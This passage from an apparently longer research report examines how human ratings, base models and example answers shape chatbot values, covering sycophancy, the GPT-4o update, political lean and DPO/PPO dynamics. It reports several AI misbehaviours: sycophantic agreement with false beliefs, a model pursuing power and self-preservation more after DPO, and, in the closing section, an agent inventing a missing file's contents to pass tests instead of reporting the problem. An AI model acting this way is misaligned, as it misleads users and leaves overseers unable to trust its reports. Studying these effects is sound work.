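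Finally, developers turn the votes into a reward and combine it with other rewards. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written guidelines, and whether users like them. The weights on these rewards shape the model's behavior, much as X's reply weight shapes its feed.

### What the datasets contain

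In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) counted the values in three training datasets. They selected 120 articles about human values from nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, and grouped the values in those articles into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF.

| Value | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
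| Information seeking (for immediate practical use) | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for deeper understanding) | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, which chose the right category in 84% of the 500 cases they checked. They ran it on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets. WebGPT Comparisons contains questions and answers from an OpenAI project on web search, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers by GPT-4.

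| Value | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean toward useful information and away from civic and prosocial values. This is true of the datasets' content, but it doesn't show what raters reward. A model learns values from a preference dataset through the value gap, the difference in expressed values between the preferred and rejected answers. In HH-RLHF, the gap is only 0.13 percentage points for wisdom and knowledge, and zero for justice. The researchers analyzed one answer per question in the other two datasets, so they could not measure a gap there.

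The method would probably miss a real gap. Many of the labels describe the user's request, which is the same for both answers. For example, the researchers labeled a question about how to buy a slave as justice and rights, even though the answer only asked whether the user was sure. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each conversation. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical until the last answer, so in a long conversation the classifier may not have reached the part that differed.

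The counts still help estimate how much a reward model can learn about a value. About 3,000 pairs of conversations in HH-RLHF (1.76%) are about justice and rights, and these are spread across topics as different as privacy and animal cruelty. The categories can't be used to test the claim about pleasure and achievement, because achievement has no category and happiness shares one with wealth, security and peace.

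### Which features win votes

Movva and colleagues looked for the value gap directly, without deciding in advance what to measure. Their method has three steps.

1. They convert both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
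2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words. Another model uses the description to label new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels match its activity.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the results mostly concern taste and judgment. The features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In a dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

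The table gives some of the larger effects, as changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Raters favored | Raters disfavored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); help with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Substantive answers about abortion (+11); a neutral, formal tone (+9) | Refusing to give an opinion on a controversy (−14); firm opinions (−8) |
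| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusals (−31); leaving out sexual roleplay (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete steps (+17); optimism without criticism (+12) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34); out-of-the-way options (−7) |

Raters in every dataset liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but their other preferences often conflicted. Chatbot Arena voters voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF raters preferred them when the request was violent or illegal. Raters on Reddit and Chatbot Arena liked jokes, but HH-RLHF raters disliked them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares the style and tone that raters prefer in different datasets, likewise found that arena voters did not favor politeness, although raters in the other datasets did.

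These results give little support to the idea that ratings generally favor pleasure. The votes for sexual content in Chatbot Arena fit it, but Community Alignment's raters disfavored unusual suggestions, which appeal to people who value stimulation. The preference for concrete steps might suggest that ratings favor agency, or even achievement, but it might equally arise because people ask an assistant for help when they want to get something done.

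A feature's name can also mislead. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Community Alignment's raters, 75% of whom described themselves as center or left-leaning, were penalizing irrelevance rather than showing a lack of concern for the environment. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers about energy policy, and would then have a bias against sustainability that its raters did not share.

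Reward models learn such patterns. One trained on Chatbot Arena votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of test questions, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer, that share rose to 46.2%, and the model did about as well as before on its other tests.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-documented tilt in this area. It resembles interpersonal conformity, Schwartz's name for not upsetting people, pursued at the expense of accuracy.

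In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

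The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Their detail may explain some of that gap, because the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

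Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up and did not necessarily believe the misconceptions, so their mistakes suggest that ratings can favor a persuasive falsehood even when it does not flatter the rater.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work they liked. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and training on example answers probably contributed.

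#### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged impulsive decisions and fueled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing how much each signal counts can reverse which answer scores higher, as it does with likes and replies on X. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

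OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up rates, so the test had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the user data looked good, a decision it later called wrong. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

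#### Newer measurements

Agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim in three preference datasets was valid before scoring how much the answers agreed with it.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Agrees less | Gap | Agrees more, leaving out ties |
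| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52% |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery.

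That conclusion is fair to the raters, but we can infer less from it about the models. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that differed. In the earlier example, strong optimization turned a smaller preference, 55%, into near certainty. Rewarding agreement with correct claims can also teach a model to agree with false ones, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment with hints.

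AI raters can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained some copies of a small Llama model on 20 such rules and others on 20 rules that rewarded the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10, 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

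The researchers had selected those values because an AI judge seemed likely to favor sycophancy when applying them. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rule can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

The same study tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. Depending on the model, the rate of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The messages and profiles were artificial, so these rates don't describe everyday conversations. But the wide range suggests that developers who train on human feedback can keep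 sycophancy low.

### Political lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) found that public reward models scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and that the gap was wider in larger models. Reward models that the researchers trained only to tell true statements from false ones also favored left-leaning statements, so raters' political opinions probably don't fully explain the preference. The base model might contribute to it, or truth might be correlated with political wording in the training data.

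Later evidence about the raters does not show a clear political lean to the left or right. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, PRISM's raters disliked both firm opinions and refusals to take any position. Training on their votes should produce a model that discusses abortion or religion at length in a balanced tone. Some people would call that neutral, but others would see a value judgment that favors tolerance over conviction.

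The sustainability result shows how an audit could go wrong. A reward model that had learned to mark down environmental advice would look right-leaning in a political test, although most of its raters were not right-leaning. Sycophancy could also mislead an audit, because a reward model that favors whatever the user already believes may look neutral when the test leaves out the user's opinions but still reward partisan answers to partisan users.

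### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from a chatbot with what they reward. It uses the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100 and then scored 29,347 answers. On average, they rated helpfulness 89.6, factual accuracy 88.7, safety 80.5 and answers that reflect their own values only 54.2.

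The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and held the other measured features constant. The table shows how the score, on a scale of 1 to 100, changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

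Length had the largest effect, but the survey had not asked about it. The priorities people stated did not predict how much weight they gave to the text features meant to represent those priorities. But most of these features were poor measures. The number of cautionary words in an answer, for instance, barely predicted how safe people thought it was. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they want, or that they say they value safety and then ignore it.

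Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had judged each model. People who gave creativity a high priority tended to score a model higher if others found it creative, and the same held on average across the seven qualities. Stated priorities were thus related to ratings when the qualities were measured as people perceive them. Ratings were also related to specific requests, as people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

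PRISM collected its data in late 2023. It capped the length of answers, and the median answer had 57 words. At that length, a longer answer often contains something useful that a shorter one lacks. Today's chatbots can write many pages, and the preference for longer answers may weaken or reverse at that length.

### Length and warmth

A preference for long answers favors some of Schwartz's values over others only if long answers express different values from short ones. PRISM's participants thought that longer answers were more informative and covered more viewpoints. Rewarding length could favor tolerance or universal concern if the extra text addresses other people's interests, but it should not change the values expressed if the extra text is repetition. A developer can check this by scoring the values in short and long answers to the same requests. Length cannot explain everything that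 raters reward, because Movva and colleagues still found effects for refusals, optimism and neutrality when they held length constant.

Warmth is closer to a value, since a warm answer expresses care for the reader. A model that becomes warmer during training has moved toward communion even if its advice stays the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

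To separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement, researchers could write four versions of each answer: warm with a needed correction, warm without it, plain with it, and plain without it. If raters prefer warmth equally whether or not the answer corrects the user, developers can reward warmth without rewarding agreement. If raters prefer warmth mainly when the correction is left out, their preference for warmth is partly a preference for not being corrected.

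### Ratings without a preference behind them

Some ratings may not express any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people sometimes answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They found similar behavior in PRISM. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 136 of the 683 cases where a person rated nearly identical exchanges twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

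They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so their mistakes skewed the ratings rather than only adding noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters out unreliable raters may therefore make a chatbot stricter without deciding to.

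The 18.6% figure concerns harm ratings. Comparisons of helpfulness may be steadier, because choosing between two answers is easier than placing one on a scale. The figure also does not show that verdicts improve when inconsistent raters are removed. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so this filtering may favor people who see harm everywhere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves a reward model. They recommend asking some raters the same question twice, which would at least show developers which judgments are stable.

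### Whether ratings reflect what users want

A defender of ratings could argue that most of these preferences are reasonable. People want direct answers because they asked a question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people prefer agreement most often when they are right, and Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings partly follow their stated priorities. On this view, a model that satisfies its users has no bias worth correcting, and a developer who overrides users' choices is imposing other values on them.

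This is a good defense of much of what raters reward, including relevance, clarity and encouragement that fits the facts. It is weaker where the rater cannot judge the answer. Someone who prefers a convincing falsehood to a correction usually wants the truth and has failed to recognize it, so following their preference would not give them what they want. The GPT-4o update raises a similar problem, because users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels when they read it, before the advice has had any consequences.

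The defense also assumes that raters represent users. Chatbot Arena voters and HH-RLHF raters prefer opposite responses to dangerous requests, and complying with those requests could hurt other people. Even on harmless matters, a single reward model can't satisfy everyone. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while the dataset as a whole strongly favors lists. A developer could let each user choose the format, but letting users choose how often the chatbot agrees with them would be harder to defend, because some would choose flattery.

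## Values inherited from the base model and the example answers

A chatbot is trained on ratings after pretraining and usually after SFT. If those earlier stages determine most of its values, raters have less influence on the finished model's values than people often assume. Researchers have tested this by changing one stage of training at a time.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of text. Christian and colleagues applied their search for high-scoring words to six public reward models based on Llama and four based on Gemma. The Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, close to what researchers usually call a medium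 effect.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found an example in two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model favored versions of "Love."

Both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based reward models favored communion over agency in their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models' top ten included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and zero. The Llama-based models favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones.

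The difference predates the reward models. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to these words, both in the versions that already followed instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had never learned from ratings. The researchers also compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models, using the mixture-weighted score. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the Llama side in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. They did not identify what in the pretraining causes the difference.

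A base model's values can affect a chatbot twice, because developers often start both the policy and the reward model from the same family. Under the exponential formula, the final odds of two answers are

final odds = starting odds × exp(λ × reward gap)

Suppose a base model gives "Freedom" twice the probability of "Love," and a reward model built on it scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher. At λ = 10, the reward difference raises the odds from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. Limiting how far the policy may move would reduce the increase but preserve the base model's 2 to 1 odds.

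### Retraining on identical comparisons

The ten public reward models differ in other ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) and used the same comparisons and training settings for both.

When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower. The Llama-based model did the opposite, scoring "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

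The same comparisons moved one model toward agency and the other toward communion, which suggests that the data favored a balance somewhere between the two starting points. This result is a useful test of the claim that ratings favor achievement and other individual goals, because a strong preference for those goals should have moved both models toward agency.

More data reduced the gap. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, they needed roughly 100,000 to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the comparisons mattered little. But the gap stayed open in two other cases:

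- Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Their distance from the Llama-based model did not shrink during training and may have grown. It was still there after 106,000 comparisons.
- A pair of public reward models by other developers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the base model's values too. Christian and colleagues did not test this separately.

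### Stances set by example answers

The next stage, SFT, can change a model's values quickly. Bhatia and colleagues trained four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that another OpenAI model generated. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach opinions.

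The researchers classified the stances of the examples relevant to their test questions. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral. In Alpaca, 67% supported the topic in question, such as immigration or climate action. Models trained on each collection shifted toward its most common stance. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, it gave neutral answers only 1 point more often and supportive answers 15 points more often.

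In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals or close to it, and only 38% weighed both sides. Bhatia and colleagues trace the refusals to GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained that model partly on human ratings, so a new model that imitates its answers can inherit the effects of those ratings even if no rater sees the new model's output. Ratings could therefore still be an earlier cause of a model's stances, even when SFT is found to set them.

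### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues next trained these models on two standard preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (the latter rated by AI). They used three algorithms: PPO; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a reward model; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They report little or no change in the models' stances.

Some of the changes are larger than that summary suggests. The table shows the change in support for three topics, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback.

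| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

A rise of 27 points is sizable next to the 38-point change from SFT. All nine figures are positive, so even ordinary comparisons may favor a supportive tone. Still, most of the changes are much smaller than those the same algorithms can produce with other data.

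Bhatia and colleagues propose a small value gap as the explanation. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Obi and colleagues' counts for HH-RLHF weakly support this. When both answers take the same stance, training has little difference in values to amplify, however many pairs a developer collects.

To test this, the researchers created a large gap by having another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer as preferred. DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, compared with 2 points in the UltraFeedback results above.

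Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, reached a similar result without writing new answers. They searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly expressed a particular value more than the other, and collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. Training on the pairs for one value with DPO consistently moved models toward that value, including models with about 30 billion parameters. Public datasets therefore contain many pairs whose answers differ in values. If raters don't consistently choose one side, the effects of these pairs will largely cancel out when a developer trains on the whole dataset.

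Stances on public issues are also only part of a model's behavior. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, a 2026 study of the open model OLMo-3, found that the share of 76 test items on which the model pursued generally useful means, such as power or self-preservation, rose from 25% to 38% after DPO.

### Why DPO and PPO gave different results

With the same artificial data, PPO did not change the Llama model's support for immigration. DPO and PPO aim at the same optimum, the exponential formula, but they approach it differently.

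DPO computes a margin for each pair, which is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards:

m = (1/λ) × [ln(π/π₀) for the preferred answer − ln(π/π₀) for the rejected answer]

Training reduces the loss −ln σ(m), where m is the margin. The loss falls from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4, but never reaches zero. In the artificial data, the same side won every time, so a larger margin always lowered the loss, and the objective set no limit on the margin. DPO also doesn't depend on what the model would say by itself, because the dataset supplies both answers.

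PPO learns only from answers that the policy writes during training, so a model that almost always stays neutral gives it few other answers to reward. On abortion, DPO reduced neutral answers by 86 points, so the WildChat-trained model must have been at least 86% neutral before DPO. If the share of supportive answers, p, is 2%, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an even split, and the same reward gap moves the model about thirteen times more slowly.

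Bhatia and colleagues emphasize another cause, the KL penalty, which keeps PPO near its starting policy. They found that weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. SimPO's objective leaves out the starting policy and targets only a fixed margin between the two answers. Training changes the model little once it reaches that margin, which may be why SimPO moved support by only 15 points.

However, part of DPO's larger effect may come from its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The researchers set this rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, though these are common settings for each algorithm.

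The starting point also changes the result. The table shows how many percentage points the models moved toward the stance on immigration that the artificial data rewarded.

| Example answers | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Support | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | +37 | +26 | −2 |

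PPO moved models trained on Alpaca further toward opposition than DPO did. These models take sides more often, which may give PPO more varied answers to learn from. However, the study reports identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so one set of Alpaca figures is probably a mistake. If either set is right, PPO's lack of effect is specific to a model that mostly stays neutral.

Experiments with survey questions support the sampling explanation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained eleven copies of a pretrained Llama model to answer political questions. The share of answers typical of Democrats in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained each copy further to try to bring it back to an even balance.

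A second round of SFT always restored balance when Democratic answers made up somewhere between 40% and 60% of the new examples. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and undoing a strong lean required a clear majority of opposing answers. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question, some copies did not return to balance with any mixture.

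GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above the average of its group. If a model picks the Democratic option 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain only that option. All the answers in such a group earn the same reward for their choice, so GRPO gives the model no signal about the alternative.

The first stage of training also had an effect that was not visible in the final answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic at the end of training and told them to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer. In models trained in two stages, this flipped 39% of the Democratic answers if the first stage had been neutral, but only 14% if it had already leaned Democratic.

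### Informing and pleasing

Murthy and colleagues used the polite-speech model to track a different trade-off, between informing people and pleasing them. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers in HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then trained them further with DPO or PPO.

The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on pleasing than training on UltraFeedback, which led to a higher weight on informing. These differences fit the datasets' purposes, since UltraFeedback's ratings reward truthfulness and following instructions.

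The base model seemed to matter more. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama, and a lower weight on self-presentation, under both datasets and both algorithms. As in Christian and colleagues' reward models, much of the change came early in training, and an inherited difference between the two models remained. But the experiment may understate the effect of the datasets, because each model trained for only one pass through the data and both datasets had already influenced the models during the imitation stage.

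DPO and PPO gave similar results here, except in the projected balance between informing and pleasing. On a scale where 1 means purely informative, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to roughly 0.7. With DPO, Qwen moved close to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which could explain why they converged. That reward model was built on Llama, so even the Qwen runs may have picked up some of Llama's values through their rewards.

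#### Models that reason before answering

Murthy and colleagues also tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in 2025. Those that reasoned before answering projected a more informative balance, by 0.23 with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one. The two budgets did not differ significantly. In the Anthropic and OpenAI models, reasoning was also associated with a higher weight on actually being informative. That weight did not differ significantly in Google's models.

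This doesn't establish that reasoning makes a model more truthful. Some of the comparisons were between models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, whose training also differed in other ways. Reasoning could also strengthen the opposite tendency. When the researchers instructed models to make people feel good, the weights moved toward a pattern the researchers associate with sycophancy, and they changed most sharply between no reasoning and a small reasoning budget.

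In survey experiments, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that models that answered directly exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data. Models that reasoned first still favored the majority opinion, but came closer to the actual proportions.

### A production model and its teachers

Most of these experiments use small models and public data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) gives evidence from models that a company released. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, trained them on Gemini's own example answers, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

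The two kinds of model scored very similarly on tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and various behaviors in response to 50,000 prompts from real users. The Google DeepMind researchers had not expected this and caution that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked how the models scored before SFT, because without those scores the comparison can't separate the effect of the example answers from that of pretraining. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case another company's could have a much larger effect. The tests measured safety rather than basic values, so two models with the same scores could still differ in how they weigh achievement against caring.

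Developers increasingly have a finished model write the example answers for the next one, which can pass on traits that nobody intended. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) examines three traits, including Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026. The researchers trained a pretrained Gemini model on answers to 10,000 prompts from another project. The doubt persisted when a finished Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the models used in that project had written them.

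Deleting the prompts whose answers mentioned dates had almost no effect on the trait, but replacing only those answers with ones from the other models removed it. The researchers don't know exactly how the trait survived the deletion. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of it, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. Expressions of distress after repeated criticism, however, depended more on the prompts than on which model had written the answers.

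Political leanings can spread in the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models, some from other families, on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' leanings in every combination, even though the questions did not ask for opinions. A developer who removes every political example from the training data could still pass on a political leaning.

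### Agreeing with the user and taking a side

A model can become more agreeable without changing its average stance on any issue, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that ratings reward sycophancy. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users support a policy and half oppose it, and that the chatbot agrees with each user half the time. If training raises this rate to 70%, the chatbot will support the policy in 70% of conversations with supporters and 30% of those with opponents, so its overall rate of support will still be 50%.

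The same reasoning applies to the value gap. When a user asks a neutral question about immigration, the two answers a rater compares may take the same position. But if the user has already stated an opinion, one answer may agree with it and the other may not, and raters in HH-RLHF were somewhat more likely to choose the one that agreed. The reward can therefore covary positively with agreement and almost not at all with support for immigration.

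Bhatia and colleagues' test would tend to miss this change because they rewrote users' statements as natural questions, which would often remove the opinion that a sycophantic model could agree with. To detect both kinds of change, a developer could ask each question with no opinion from the user, with an opinion in favor, and with an opinion against. A change in the answer to the first version would indicate a new stance, and a wider gap between the answers to the other two would indicate sycophancy.

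Other evidence suggests that ratings mainly affect manner. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Murthy and colleagues' weights on informing and pleasing also describe how a speaker treats a listener, and they changed with the choice of dataset. But this depends on the data. Training on Community Alignment, for instance, could also change what a model says about the environment.

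### Larger models and private data

Christian and colleagues retrained reward models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, and Bhatia and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion. Larger models might need more or fewer comparisons to overcome what they inherit. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with size in existing models of up to 70 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to remove it. But those were finished language models, and nobody in these studies retrained reward models of that size on identical data.

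The single-word results also don't show how a chatbot would behave, because Christian and colleagues trained reward models but did not use them to train policies. One could test this directly by training two copies of the same policy, one with a Llama-based reward model and one with a Gemma-based one, and comparing their advice on questions such as whether to accept a promotion that means moving away from family. If the inherited difference matters in practice, the copy trained with the Llama-based reward model should recommend the promotion more often.

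Public preference datasets may not represent the data companies use. HH-RLHF dates from 2022. UltraFeedback's ratings come from AI, so much of the evidence about human ratings in these experiments comes from one dataset. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues started with 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models, but dropped 17 from their DPO experiments because public datasets contained too few suitable pairs. If a company collected comparisons specifically about such values, its data would have the value gap that public data usually lack, and its ratings could change the model's values much more.

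## Whether rewarding task completion favors achievement and power

A coding agent may earn a reward of 1 if its code passes a set of automatic tests and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but the agent earns nothing extra for honesty, restraint or care along the way. If giving these up makes success more likely, training will reinforce doing so.

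Suppose an agent can't finish a task properly because a file is missing. It can report the problem and get no reward, or invent the file's contents, which passes the tests 30% of the time. Before training, it invents the contents in 10% of such cases and reports the problem in the rest. Under the exponential formula with λ = 10, the average reward of 0.3 for inventing the contents multiplies the odds of doing so by about 20, which raises the rate to 69%. If an accurate report also received a reward of 0.3, the rate would stay at 10%.

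A reward for task completion omits honesty, making it the kind of omitted attribute Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed, but honesty doesn't always compete with success. An agent that keeps accurate notes may find its own bugs faster. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the same reward increased a trait that was more common among good actions and reduced one that was more common among bad actions. So whether a reward for success favors ambition, honesty or neither depends on what succeeds in the training tasks.

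### Persistence, reward-seeking and ambition

People often describe agents that cheat or refuse to give up as ambitious, but this can mean several things.

| Trait | What would show it |
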